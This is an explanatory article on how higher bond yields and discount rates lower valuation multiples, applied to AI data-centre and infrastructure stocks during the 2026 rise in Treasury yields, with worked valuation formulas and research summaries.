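# How rising interest rates lower share valuations, and what that means for AI infrastructure stocks

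## Interest rates, valuation multiples and the companies building AI data centres

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's earnings for as long as the company lasts, and most of those earnings lie in the future. The price of a share therefore depends on what future money is worth today, which depends largely on interest rates. When government bonds pay more, investors can earn more without taking risks, so they usually pay less for cash that a company might produce in ten years.

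Rising interest rates matter particularly for companies that build data centres for artificial intelligence (AI), the large halls of specialised chips on which firms train and run AI models. Investors expect much of the profit from these buildings to come years from now, and the companies now borrow heavily to build them. In autumn 2026 the yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 5% and AI shares fell. How much of that fall was due to higher yields is disputed.

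### Present value and the discount rate

The discount rate is the yearly return that investors require. They use it to convert future cash into its value today, which is its present value. An investor who requires 8% a year would pay at most $46.32 now for $100 due in ten years, because $46.32 growing at 8% a year becomes $100 by then. In general, a payment of C dollars due in n years has a present value of C ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ, where r is the discount rate. Raising the rate to 9% lowers the present value of the same $100 to 100 ÷ 1.09¹⁰ = $42.24.

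One extra percentage point has cut the value by about 9%, although the payment is still $100. If the money were due in one year instead of ten, the value would fall by less than 1%, from $92.60 to $91.70, because the higher rate would apply only once. A share is a claim on a long series of uncertain payments, some near and some distant, and the same calculation applies to each.

The discount rate for shares is the ten-year yield plus the equity risk premium. The ten-year yield is the annual return on a ten-year US Treasury bond. Analysts start with it because the bond runs for a long time and has a very small risk of default. The equity risk premium is the extra return that investors require for holding shares instead of safe government bonds. If the yield is 4% and the premium is 4%, the discount rate is 8%. If the yield then rises to 5% and the premium doesn't change, the discount rate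 is 9%, as in the sum above.

The equity risk premium may change too, however. If investors grow more confident about profits, they may accept a premium of 3%, in which case the discount rate is still 8% and the higher yield does not lower valuations. Nobody can observe the premium directly, so analysts infer it from share prices and profit forecasts. Their estimates differ, which leaves much room for disagreement about how a given rise in yields should affect share prices.

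The ten-year yield depends on the average short-term interest rate that investors expect over the decade, because they could instead buy a short-term bond and reinvest the money each time one matures. That average reflects the inflation they expect plus a real return. The yield usually also includes a term premium, the extra yield investors require for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones, since inflation or interest rates may turn out higher than they expected.

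The effect on shares depends on which part of the yield is changing. If yields rise because investors expect more inflation, companies can probably raise their own prices too, which makes future profits in dollars larger. A higher term premium doesn't raise profits in this way. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) for September report that Treasury yields at maturities of two to ten years rose by around 35 basis points (0.35 percentage points) between the committee's July and September meetings. Compensation for inflation accounted for most of the rise in shorter-term yields, while real rates accounted for most of the rise in longer-term ones. Market commentators also pointed to a higher term premium, which they attributed partly to heavy borrowing to build AI data centres, though how much that borrowing matters is contested.

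### The policy rate and the ten-year yield in 2026

News reports that "interest rates" have gone up often refer to the policy rate. In the United States this is the federal funds rate, which banks charge one another for overnight loans. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the country's central bank, sets a target range for it. Bond trading, not the Fed, sets the ten-year Treasury yield, which matters more than the policy rate for mortgages and corporate loans (Roytburg, 2026, *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*). The ten-year yield also matters more for shares, because an overnight rate is a poor guide to the value of cash due in 2036. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Fed, called the ten-year Treasury "the most important asset anywhere in the world".

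The policy rate and the ten-year yield influence each other, since expected policy rates are part of the yield, but they can move in opposite directions. As Tiarsmith (2026) explains in *Bond Buyers Are Pulling the 10-Year Treasury Yield Lower*, long-term yields can fall while short-term rates rise if investors think that raising the policy rate will cool the economy.

In 2026 the ten-year Treasury yield rose well before the Fed changed its policy rate. The yield was 4.19% on 2 January, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*. It first touched 5% on 14 September, reaching 5.01% before slipping back to about 4.99%, according to National Mortgage News' *US 10-year breaches 5% as inflation, supply worries mount* (2026). The policy rate did not change over those eight months. The Fed kept its target range at 3.5–3.75%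 in January (Federal Reserve, 2026) and was still holding it there at the end of July (Federal Reserve, 2026).

The Fed raised its target range to 3.75–4% on 16 September, its first increase since 2023 (Revell, 2026, *Federal Reserve hikes interest rates for first time since 2023*). The ten-year Treasury yield had already risen by about 0.8 percentage points by then, partly because investors expected the increase. The day before the decision, market prices implied a 92.7% chance of an increase, according to Reuters' *US 10-year Treasury yield hits 19-year high with Fed decision eyed* (2026).

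Yields kept climbing for a few weeks. Reuters' *10 year US Treasury yield hits highest since 2002* (2026) reported the ten-year at 5.342% on 1 October, above its 2007 peak, after its biggest quarterly rise this century. Conlon and Bhaimiya's *10-year Treasury note yield hits highest level since 2002* (2026) reported it trading at 5.35% on 7 October. Accounts of the October high differ by a few basis points because these are intraday figures, and the official once-a-day series runs slightly lower. That series had reached only 5.29% by 8 October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Pulls Back to 5.22% After a Relentless Climb* (2026).

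The yield then fell back to 4.94% by 30 October, according to Treasury data in EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Yields Fell as the Fed Held Rates Steady in October* (2026). Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026) shows that the Fed had voted 10 to 2 two days earlier to leave its target range unchanged. In November the ten-year yield moved between 4.84% and 5.15%, according to Tiarsmith's figures. It was 4.979% in early trading on 1 December, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026). Later that day, the trade journalist Liezel Once (2026) reported in *10-year Treasury yield pushes back above 5%* that it had risen above 5% again.

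The Fed has not changed interest rates since September. Its next decision is due on 9 December, and at the start of the month investors considered another quarter-point increase almost certain. The ten-year yield was about 0.8 percentage points higher than in January. An investor who sets the discount rate by adding a fixed premium to that yield would have raised it by the same amount, a little less than the increase from 8% to 9% in the present-value calculation.

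### Valuation multiples

Investors usually discuss shares in terms of multiples, which are quicker to work out than present values and need fewer assumptions. A multiple is a share price divided by a yearly figure per share. The most common is the price-to-earnings ratio, or P/E, which uses the company's profit. A share that costs $100 and earned $4 over the past year has a P/E of 25. The forward P/E uses the earnings that analysts forecast for the next twelve months, so if they expect $5, the forward P/E is 20. The forward P/E is often more sensible for a fast-growing company, but it can make a share look cheap when analysts are too optimistic.

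P/E is of little use for companies that make little or no profit. A $100 share with earnings of ten cents has a P/E of 1,000, which is almost no help in judging whether the price is reasonable, and a company that makes a loss has no meaningful P/E. Investors value such companies with the price-to-sales ratio, or P/S, since even a loss-making company has sales. But P/S does not reflect costs, including interest on debt, so two companies can have the same P/S even if one of them must pay most of its revenue to its lenders. This is a serious limitation when valuing companies that borrow to build data centres.

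A valuation multiple divides a company's share price, which reflects many years of future profit, by a single year's profit. A higher discount rate reduces the present value of profits in later years and so, other things being equal, lowers the multiple. Faster expected growth raises it.

A multiple can also fall without the share price falling. If earnings on the $100 share rise from $4 to $5 over a year and its price rises to $110, the P/E drops from 25 to 22, but the shareholder is 10% better off. Something like this happened to the US market in 2026. According to the minutes of the Federal Reserve's September meeting, the official responsible for its market operations said that the year's rise in share prices was entirely due to strong actual and expected earnings, and that P/E multiples had declined. Yields had risen substantially by then, which would be expected to lower multiples.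 But multiples also tend to fall when profits jump and investors doubt that the jump will last, and the market-wide figure isn't enough to separate the two effects.

### The companies

"AI infrastructure stocks" is a loose label for shares in several different kinds of business. All of them depend on capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips, but they differ in who does the spending and where the money comes from.

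The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Most of them rent out computing power and sell software over the internet, but Meta makes most of its money from advertising and builds data centres largely for its own products. For years the biggest of these companies could pay for new data centres with cash from their existing businesses, but that is now harder. Roytburg reports that hyperscalers' capital spending is close to 100% of their operating cash flow, which leaves free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) near zero, and negative at some companies. They now issue bonds to raise the rest. The five issued $121 billion of US corporate bonds in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, according to BofA Securities.

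Neoclouds, of which CoreWeave is the best known, are younger companies that rent out AI computing to model developers and sometimes to hyperscalers. They have no large older business to draw on, so they pay for chips and buildings mostly with debt, often pledging the chips and their customers' contracts as security. Like any company that issues bonds, a neocloud pays the government's yield plus a credit spread, which reflects the risk of default. The spread can change a lot in a short time. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) notes that CoreWeave's bonds fell below 80 cents on the dollar in mid-October 2026. Treasury yields were falling that week, so government yields alone are a poor measure of what a neocloud would have to pay to borrow more.

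Data-centre developers find land, secure a power supply and put up the buildings. They typically finance this with construction loans, which lenders grant because a hyperscaler or neocloud has committed to a long lease. Landlords own finished data centres and rent out the space and power. Two of the largest, Equinix and Digital Realty, are US real estate investment trusts, which must distribute at least 90% of their taxable income to shareholders. This leaves them little profit to fund expansion, so they rely on borrowing and selling new shares. A lease that has not yet begun commits the tenant to years of payments but does not appear as debt on its balance sheet. Such leases, along with purchase contracts and guarantees that a company does not record as debt, are called off-balance-sheet commitments.

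The last group of companies makes chips and equipment. Nvidia designs the processors that do most AI work, and other firms supply memory, networking gear, cooling systems and turbines. Nvidia funds its growth mainly from its own profits, which is easier because contractors own the factories that make its chips, so it needs to borrow much less than CoreWeave does. But its revenue comes from its customers' capital spending, so higher borrowing costs can still reduce its sales by leading them to spend less.

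## The view that higher yields must lower AI share valuations

Many investors believe that when Treasury yields rise, AI shares must become cheaper relative to their profits, because so much of the profit is far in the future. The argument is mostly arithmetic. Adding one percentage point to the discount rate can reduce a company's value by a tenth to a third, depending on how fast the company is growing.

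Investors used the same reasoning when rates were falling. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Are the current rich global equity valuations justified?* attributes part of the rise in US multiples to lower interest rates, which increase the present value of future cash flows. By that logic, investors should pay less for a dollar of profit when rates rise.

### The constant-growth formula

Suppose a company will pay its shareholders C dollars a year from now, and that the payment then grows at a rate g every year for ever. At a discount rate of r, the payments are worth

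V = C/(1 + r) + C(1 + g)/(1 + r)² + C(1 + g)²/(1 + r)³ + …

Each term is the previous one multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). Multiplying the whole series by that fraction therefore gives the same series without its first term:

V × (1 + g)/(1 + r) = V − C/(1 + r)

Multiplying both sides by 1 + r and collecting the terms in V leaves

V = C/(r − g)

This is the constant-growth formula, often called the Gordon growth model after the economist Myron Gordon. *Competitive Advantage Period* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) gives the example of a company with $2 of cash to distribute, a discount rate of 7% and growth of 3%, which is worth 2 ÷ 0.04 = $50. At a discount rate of 8%, it would be worth 2 ÷ 0.05 = $40. The discount rate rises by a seventh but the value falls by a fifth, because value depends on the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, which widens by a quarter.

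The formula works only if r is greater than g. As g approaches r, the calculated value rises towards infinity. Mauboussin and Callahan of Morgan Stanley warn that this makes the model easy to abuse, particularly when the assumed growth rate is well above inflation.

### Paying for growth

Companies usually have to invest to grow, and the cash they invest can't go to shareholders. How much they must invest depends on their return on invested capital, or ROIC, which here means the yearly profit from each dollar of new investment. A company with a profit of $100 and an ROIC of 20% has to invest $25 to earn an extra $5 next year, which is 5% growth. That leaves $75 for shareholders. In general, growth at a rate g uses up a fraction g/ROIC of profit.

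If E is next year's profit, the cash left for shareholders is E × (1 − g/ROIC). Putting this into the constant-growth formula in place of C, and dividing by E, gives

forward P/E = (1 − g/ROIC)/(r − g)

SOAS University of London's *Introduction to Valuation* (2023) derives the same result for a whole company, and O'Reilly's *The Math of Value* calls it the key value driver formula. Both use the average cost of a company's debt and equity as the discount rate. For a company without debt, this rate is the return its shareholders require. Debt makes shares riskier in ways a multiple doesn't capture, which is the basis of a separate argument about borrowing costs.

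With ROIC at 20%, raising the discount rate from 8% to 9% has the following effect.

| Growth rate | Forward P/E at 8% | Forward P/E at 9% | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 11.1 | 11% |
| 3% | 17.0 | 14.2 | 17% |
| 5% | 25.0 | 18.8 | 25% |
| 6% | 35.0 | 23.3 | 33% |

The companies with the highest multiples lose the most, even as a percentage. They lose value without any bad news, since each company's profit for next year, growth rate and return on investment are the same in both columns.

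If profit margins hold, the price-to-sales ratio (P/S) falls by the same percentage as the price-to-earnings ratio (P/E). P/S is P/E multiplied by the profit margin, so a company with a P/E of 25 and a margin of 20% has a P/S of 5. When its P/E drops to 18.8, its P/S drops to 3.75, again a fall of 25%. Investors can therefore apply the argument to a company that does not yet make a profit, although they have to guess its eventual margin.

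Growth adds value only if the return on new investment exceeds the discount rate. SOAS University of London compares two companies that each earn 100 next year, grow at 5% and have a discount rate of 10%. One has a return on invested capital of 20% and is worth 1,500. The other has a return of 10%, must reinvest half its profit to grow at the same speed, and is worth 1,000. It would be worth the same if it never grew, since 100 ÷ 0.10 is also 1,000.

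A share's value can therefore be split into two parts, an approach that Mauboussin and Callahan trace to a 1961 paper by the economists Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani. The first part is what the company would be worth if its profit stayed level for ever. At a discount rate of 8%, this is 12.5 times profit for any company. The second part is the value of future growth. In the 5% growth row of the table, each part makes up half of the P/E of 25. Raising the discount rate to 9% lowers the level-profit part by 11%, from 12.5 to 11.1, but lowers the growth part by 39%, from 12.5 to 7.6. The growth part loses value both because investors discount the rewards of growth more heavily and because the margin between ROIC and the discount rate narrows.

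By this measure, the US market was unusually exposed before yields rose. Mauboussin and Callahan estimate that from 1961 to 2025, future growth accounted for an average of about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of around 500 of the largest US companies. At the beginning of 2026, it accounted for nearly half.

No company grows at 5% on 20% returns for ever, and SOAS University of London itself describes constant growth and constant returns as strong assumptions. But dropping them changes the result less than one might expect. *The Math of Value and Growth* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2020) models a company whose profit grows by 10% a year for 15 years, with a 20% return on new investment, and then stays level. At a discount rate of 6.7%, its P/E is 32.3. Repeating the calculation at 7.7% gives 25.9, a fall of 20%. In the same model, cutting growth from 10% to 7% for all 15 years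 lowers the P/E by 23%, only slightly more than adding one percentage point to the discount rate.

### Equity duration

Equity duration is the approximate percentage fall in a share's value when its discount rate rises by one percentage point. The idea comes from bonds, where duration originally meant the average number of years an investor waits for payments, weighted by their present value. Dividing that average by 1 + r, where r is the discount rate, gives the approximate percentage fall in price.

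Under the constant-growth formula, equity duration is 1/(r − g). At a discount rate of 8%, it is 20 for a company growing at 3% and 33 for one growing at 5%. Duration is longer when r is closer to g because growth offsets more of the discounting, so distant payments make up more of the total value. With r at 8% and g at 5%, a payment made thirty years from now is worth 44% as much today as next year's payment.

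The actual falls in the table, 17% and 25%, are smaller than these durations imply because duration measures the slope of a curve at its starting point, and the curve flattens as the discount rate rises. For the company growing at 5%, raising the discount rate from 8% to 9% lowers its value by 25%, and raising it again to 10% lowers it by another 20%. Multiples are therefore most sensitive to rate changes when discount rates are low and shares are already expensive.

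In *Implied Equity Duration*, Dechow, Sloan and Soliman (2004) estimated durations for US companies from their accounts and share prices between 1961 and 1999. They forecast ten years of cash flow for each company, then assumed that the rest of its share price reflected a level stream of cash flow after that. The average duration was 15.1 years. Alaska Air's duration in 1999 was only 10.0 years because its forecast cash flows for the next ten years accounted for 64% of its market value.

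Amazon in 1999 had a duration of 23.0 years. It was growing very quickly but making heavy losses, and in the forecast it needed more money from shareholders until the eighth year, when it began to pay them. The present value of its cash flow over the ten forecast years was minus 21% of its market value, so its later cash flow had to be worth 121%. At the 12% discount rate that Dechow and colleagues used, the two durations imply that raising the rate by one percentage point would lower Alaska Air's value by about 9% and Amazon's by about 21%.

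The similarity to a company now borrowing to build data centres is clear enough, but the estimates are rough. Dechow and colleagues applied the same discount rate to every company and assumed no growth after year ten, so their method is better at ranking companies than at predicting how far a particular share will fall. Formulas that allow for growth often produce durations above 50 years for growth companies, according to Lewin and Satchell's *The Derivation of a New Model of Equity Duration*, whereas durations measured from actual share prices are much shorter.

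### A company with no cash for five years

An example separates the effect of waiting for profits from the effect of growth. A hypothetical company with no debt spends everything it earns on data centres for five years, so its free cash flow is zero. In year six its free cash flow is $10 billion, which then grows by 4% a year for ever.

At a discount rate of 9%, the constant-growth formula gives the cash flows a value of 10 ÷ (0.09 − 0.04) = 200 at the end of year five. Discounting this by five years gives a value today of 200 ÷ 1.09⁵ = 130. At 10%, the value at the end of year five is 10 ÷ 0.06 = 166.7, and the company's value today is 166.7 ÷ 1.10⁵ = 103.5, which is 20% lower than at 9%.

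If the same cash flows began a year from now, the company would be worth 200 at 9% and 166.7 at 10%, a fall of 17%. The five-year wait therefore makes the fall only slightly bigger. Most of the fall comes from the long stream of growing payments after year six, which any company with good prospects also has. In this example, how long investors expect growth to continue once it starts matters more than the delay before profits arrive, which commentary on AI shares tends to stress.

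The company's current profit is a poor guide to what it will earn once the building is finished, so investors might quote its price-to-sales (P/S) ratio instead. If it has sales of 20 this year, its P/S falls from 6.5 to 5.2, even though its sales and expected cash flows haven't changed.

Adding the ten-year yield's 2026 rise of about 0.8 percentage points to a 9% discount rate gives 9.8%. On the arithmetic alone, that would have lowered the value of a company like the example by 17%, to 108.

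### Competition and the return on investment

Higher yields would do more harm if returns on investment were also falling. Michel Lerner, head of HOLT, a research unit at the bank UBS, thinks this is likely. In a note published on 27 October 2026, he argued that investors value AI shares as if they were "exempt from normal competitive market dynamics and basic corporate finance principles", according to MarketWatch's *AI stocks haven't played by the normal valuation rules* (2026).

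Lerner measures profitability by cash flow return on investment (CFROI), which is roughly the cash a business generates each year as a percentage of the money invested in it. AI companies' CFROI is at a record high, and their share prices increasingly depend on it staying there. Lerner finds that if CFROI returned to its usual level, AI shares would rank in the 90th percentile for expensiveness.

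Cash flow return on investment (CFROI) for semiconductor companies is on course to triple between 2024 and 2027. Only 1% of companies have managed such an increase since 1950, and only 16% of those still had the same CFROI five years later. *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0*, a May 2026 study summarised by Eaton Vance, found the growth projections for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, highly improbable compared with the records of past companies, although rapid adoption counts in OpenAI's favour.

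Lerner's 16% is less alarming than it sounds, because a company could miss the mark and still be extremely profitable. Suppose the return on new investment fell from 60% to 40%. With growth of 5% and a discount rate of 8%, the forward P/E would fall only from 30.6 to 29.2. Multiples fall sharply only when returns on new investment approach the discount rate. Profit from existing assets might also fall, which would be more serious.

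Lerner's figures for capital expenditure are a reason to think they might. He expects hyperscalers to triple their spending between 2025 and 2028, to about $1.28 trillion, and says that past investment surges "permanently diluted the CFROI of high-return businesses". Companies usually build their most profitable projects first. When several of them add the same kind of capacity at once, they may also have to cut prices to fill it. Mauboussin and Callahan's 2020 paper borrows an example from Columbia Business School professor Bruce Greenwald, in which an imaginary toaster maker's high returns attract competitors until new investment earns no more than the cost of capital. Greenwald concludes that "in the long run, everything is a toaster". How long that takes varies widely. Mauboussin and Callahan's 2026 paper finds that share prices typically imply between 5 and 20 years of returns above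 the cost of capital.

The P/E formula can show what a lower return would do alone and in combination with a higher discount rate. Growth is 5% throughout.

| Return on new investment | Forward P/E at 8% | Forward P/E at 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.0 | 18.8 |
| 15% | 22.2 | 16.7 |
| 10% | 16.7 | 12.5 |

If ROIC halves from 20% to 10%, the P/E falls by a third with no change in the discount rate. If the discount rate also rises to 9%, the P/E falls by half. The company in the bottom row must spend half its profit, instead of a quarter, to keep growing at 5%. It could instead keep spending a quarter and accept growth of 2.5%, but its P/E would then be even lower, at 13.6 with a discount rate of 8% and 11.5 with a rate of 9%.

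Low returns also leave less room for error. A project that earns 10% is comfortably worth building when investors require 8%, but only barely when they require 9%. Lerner made this point in an earlier note, which the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (Eastmoney) reported in *瑞银：美债危机下美股尤其脆弱 AI相关股票面临最大风险* (2026). Higher bond yields raise the minimum return that a growth project must offer, and he thought this mattered especially for AI infrastructure because investors already doubted what it would earn. He also described the US as the developed world's longest-duration stock market, because the prices of AI companies in particular imply record future cash flows.

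Much of Lerner's case does not depend on higher yields. Competition can erode returns at any interest rate, and cheaper Chinese rivals, another of his worries, have little to do with the US Treasury market. Higher yields would increase shareholders' losses if returns fell, but they do not make that fall more likely, except perhaps by making the spending harder to fund. Not everyone expects returns to fall. According to MarketWatch, Laura Cooper, a strategist at the asset manager Nuveen, told clients the same week that hyperscalers' order backlogs pointed to strong future revenue, though she accepted that expectations left less room for disappointment.

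### What has to stay the same

The claim that higher yields *must* lower valuations depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. Written out in full, the gap that determines value, r − g, is

ten-year yield + equity risk premium − growth

If the yield rises by one percentage point, the gap widens by the same amount only if the equity risk premium and expected growth both stay the same. If the premium falls by half a point because investors have become more confident, the example company's discount rate is 9.5% instead of 10%, and its value falls by 11%, from 130 to 115.5, instead of by 20%. If the premium stays the same but expected growth after year six rises from 4% to 5%, the company is worth 124, close to its original value. People who think profit growth outweighs higher yields are mostly arguing about this last case.

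The usual calculation also requires the higher discount rate to be permanent, since the formula applies it to every future year, while a ten-year yield covers only ten. If the example company's discount rate were 10% for ten years and then returned to 9%, its value would fall to 119, a loss of about 8%. If the higher rate lasted thirty years, the loss would be 16%. Short-lived increases in yields should therefore lower valuations much less than the usual calculation implies. In 2026 there was some reason to expect a lasting increase, because yields on thirty-year Treasury bonds had reached their highest in two decades, as Fraser Jenkins (2026) notes in *An Invidious Choice?*, a paper for the asset manager AllianceBernstein.

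Two papers offer some support for putting so much weight on the discount rate. *Equity Duration and Predictability* argues that as companies' cash flows move further into the future, lasting changes in the return investors require become more important to prices than changes in growth. *Valuation Duration of the Stock Market* (2023) finds that near-term cash flows are highly predictable and long-term ones are not. It concludes that when investors pay more for distant cash relative to near cash, the likely reason is a lower discount rate or exuberance about long-term growth, since they have little solid information about distant cash. But both papers are about the whole discount rate, which includes the equity risk premium as well as Treasury yields. A fall in the premium could cancel out a rise in yields, and even if it didn't, exuberance could keep prices high for a while.

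Growth and interest rates also tend to move together, which weakens the assumption. Mauboussin and Callahan (2020) found that in US data from 1881 to 2020, P/E multiples were lowest when real (after-inflation) interest rates were either very low or very high, and highest in between. Very low rates usually came with slow growth, so investors did not pay more for shares. A rise in yields from a low level may therefore reflect a stronger economy, and multiples need not fall. At higher levels, the data give more support to the discount-rate view.

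Longer-term yields rose in the summer of 2026 mostly because real rates rose, so higher inflation would not have raised g enough to offset the increase. Some investors take higher real yields as a sign of faster growth ahead. Fraser Jenkins is sceptical and thinks it equally likely that they reflect long-run distrust of government finances, which would raise the discount rate without adding to profits. On this account, higher yields had already been pushing share valuations down by September, but analysts were raising their expectations for AI quickly enough to hide the effect.

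## The view that profit growth outweighs higher yields

Investors who expect AI shares to withstand higher yields mostly accept that a higher discount rate lowers the present value of future profits, but they object to holding everything else constant. Yields often rise because the economy is growing faster, which also raises profits.

The example company, which has no free cash flow until year six, falls in value by 20%, from $130 billion to $103.5 billion, when its discount rate rises from 9% to 10%. If growth after year six also rises from 4% to 5%, the company is worth 10 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05) ÷ 1.10⁵ = $124 billion, a fall of only 4.5%. Shareholders still lose money because the higher discount rate applies from today, while the faster growth starts only after year six. If free cash flow in year six were also $10.5 billion instead of $10 billion, they would lose nothing.

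Higher cash flows could also offset higher rates, even if growth stayed at 4%. Cash flows would have to be 26% higher to cancel the extra percentage point (130 ÷ 103.5 = 1.26), and 20% higher to cancel the 0.8-point rise in the ten-year yield during 2026.

However, these percentages apply to every future payment. If only the first five payments were higher, they would have to more than double to offset the extra percentage point, because at a 10% discount rate they account for only a quarter of the company's value. A short profit boom therefore helps much less than a modest improvement that lasts.

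### Why the cause of a rise in yields matters

The table shows how a one-point rise in the ten-year yield would affect the example company, depending on why it happened.

| Reason for the rise | What else changes | Value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster economic growth | Growth after year six rises to 5% | $124bn | −4.5% |
| Higher expected inflation | Every payment keeps up with prices | $130bn | None |
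| Less fear of a downturn | The equity risk premium falls by one point | $130bn | None |
| Higher term premium or worry about government debt | Nothing | $103.5bn | −20% |

The inflation row is optimistic, because a data-centre landlord with fixed rents can't raise them until its leases end, although inflation would also reduce the real burden of any fixed-rate debt. The last row may be too pessimistic in the case of government debt. If investors demand a higher yield because Treasuries have become riskier, they may not demand the same increase from shares.

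Gormsen and Lazarus (2025), in *Equity Duration and Interest Rates*, set out a model of these differences and tested it on data going back to 1990. They split the real interest rate into three parts:

real rate = ρ + γg − L

Here ρ is "pure discounting", roughly how impatient people are to spend. Expected growth is g, and γ measures how strongly growth affects interest rates. L is the effect of uncertainty, which makes people save more and so pushes rates down.

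They then work out how each part affects the equity yield, which is roughly a share's dividend divided by its price. A higher equity yield means a lower valuation. If pure discounting raises the real rate by one point, the equity yield also rises by one point. If faster growth raises the real rate by one point, the equity yield changes by (γ − λ)/γ points, where λ is the percentage by which dividends rise when the economy's consumption rises by 1%. With γ at 2 and λ at 1, the equity yield rises by half a point. With both at 2, it doesn't change. If λ is larger than γ, the equity yield falls, so shares become more expensive even though interest rates have risen.

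To test this, Gormsen and Lazarus took real rates and growth from professional forecasts, estimated uncertainty from option prices, and treated the remainder as pure discounting. Across the G7 countries, the change in a country's real rate since 1990 explained essentially none of the change in its share valuations, while the pure discounting part explained about 80%. In the United States, only about 35% of the fall in real rates was pure discounting, so assuming that the whole fall raised share valuations would overstate the effect almost threefold. A later version of the work, *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations* (Gormsen and Lazarus, 2026), reports the same proportions.

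They also sorted companies by how far in the future their cash flows lay. Shares with distant cash flows were no more sensitive than others to interest-rate changes in general, but were significantly more sensitive to pure discounting. If AI shares behave the same way, some rises in yields should hurt them badly while others hardly matter.

The 80% figure is somewhat uncertain because it is based on seven countries. Pure discounting is a residual, so it includes any error in the growth forecasts or the measure of uncertainty. The model also does not directly account for the term premium, which may have contributed to the rise in yields in 2026.

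Wang (2026), in *Rate Risk and Rate Insurance*, describes a similar offset for shareholders. Interest rates tend to rise in good times, when companies also pay out more, and fall in bad times, which cushions share prices. But research summarised by Evidence Investor finds no reliable positive relationship across countries between economic growth and shareholder returns. Growth in earnings per share mattered more, and its correlation with real share returns was 0.54 between 1996 and 2019. A company that issues many new shares to pay for data centres can increase its total profit without increasing its earnings per share.

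### Transformative AI and real interest rates

AI itself might raise interest rates. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that investors who expected transformative AI would drive up real rates. They define transformative AI as technology that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction.

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so interest rates must rise to persuade enough of them to lend. People who expect to be dead in ten years have little reason to save either. Both expectations therefore push rates in the same direction. In the simplest version of the argument, which leaves out uncertainty,

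real rate = ρ + g/σ

where σ is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, a measure of how willing people are to postpone spending in return for interest. It corresponds to 1/γ in Gormsen and Lazarus's model. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives a real rate of 31%. A higher risk of extinction works through ρ.

Chow and colleagues looked for this relationship in survey forecasts and bond yields from many countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, although expected growth explained only a small part of the movement in rates.

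The effect on shares is less clear, because faster growth raises both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them. In the constant-growth formula, which effect is larger depends on σ. Suppose ρ is 3%, payouts to shareholders grow as fast as the economy, and growth rises from 1% to 2%. With no risk premium, the results are as follows.

| σ | Real rate before and after | Price ÷ next year's payout before and after |
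|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% → 7% | 25 → 20 |
| 1 | 4% → 5% | 33 → 33 |
| 2 | 3.5% → 4% | 40 → 50 |

Faster growth lowers the average share's valuation if σ is below 1 and raises it if σ is above 1. (One sentence in the 2023 draft reverses this condition, but the example after it is correct.) Economists disagree widely about the value of σ. Chow and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.1, based on mortgage borrowing, at which news of faster growth would make share prices fall sharply. Their own regressions imply a value of nearly 2, which would make prices rise, but Chow and colleagues put little weight on the exact number.

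Unlike the average company, AI companies could grow much faster than the economy. If the example company's discount rate rose to 10% and its growth after year six rose to 6%, it would be worth $155 billion, 19% more than its original value. A company that AI did not help would lose a fifth of its value from the same rise in its discount rate.

Today's AI shares also might not be the ones that gain. Chow and colleagues point out that a private company might develop the technology first, or that a government might seize the profits. Shares would be worthless if AI caused human extinction.

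*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Contrary to the simple theory, long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

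Andrews and Farboodi give several possible explanations. Investors may have become less hopeful about consumption growth, or may have thought an extreme outcome less likely. Alternatively, AI may shift income towards wealthy people who save much of it, in which case yields could fall even as expected growth rises. If that last explanation is right, AI shareholders would benefit from both higher profits and a lower discount rate, but the rise in yields in 2026 would have had little to do with optimism about AI.

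The size of the 2026 rise in yields doesn't establish whether investors expect AI to speed up growth. When Chow and colleagues first published their argument, real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, and they concluded that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were underestimating it. A ten-year yield of 5% is still far below anything their formula gives for 30% growth, but it could fit more moderate expectations. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the AI industry's spending implies long-run growth of about 7% a year, with substantial risk. In their model, this raises the risk-free rate by only about half a percentage point but the equity premium by about three points. On those figures, most of the increase in the discount rate for shares would come from the risk of AI, and little of it would appear in Treasury yields.

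Even unjustified optimism could also raise interest rates and share prices together. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) presents a model in which high valuations encourage investment, pushing up real rates. If the optimism lasts long enough, the economy builds enough capital to stay on a richer path, but share valuations may still fall afterwards.

### Earnings in 2026

For much of 2026, profit growth outweighed higher yields for the market as a whole. By early September the ten-year yield had reached about 4.79%, its highest since November 2023, yet the S&P 500 was up more than 11% for the year, according to International Business Times' *Higher Bond Yields Haven't Broken The Stock Rally Yet* (2026). Multiples had fallen over the same months, so expected earnings must have risen by more than 11%. Keith Lerner of Truist Advisory Services warned that investors would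 probably pay more attention to the wider economy once companies had finished reporting second-quarter results.

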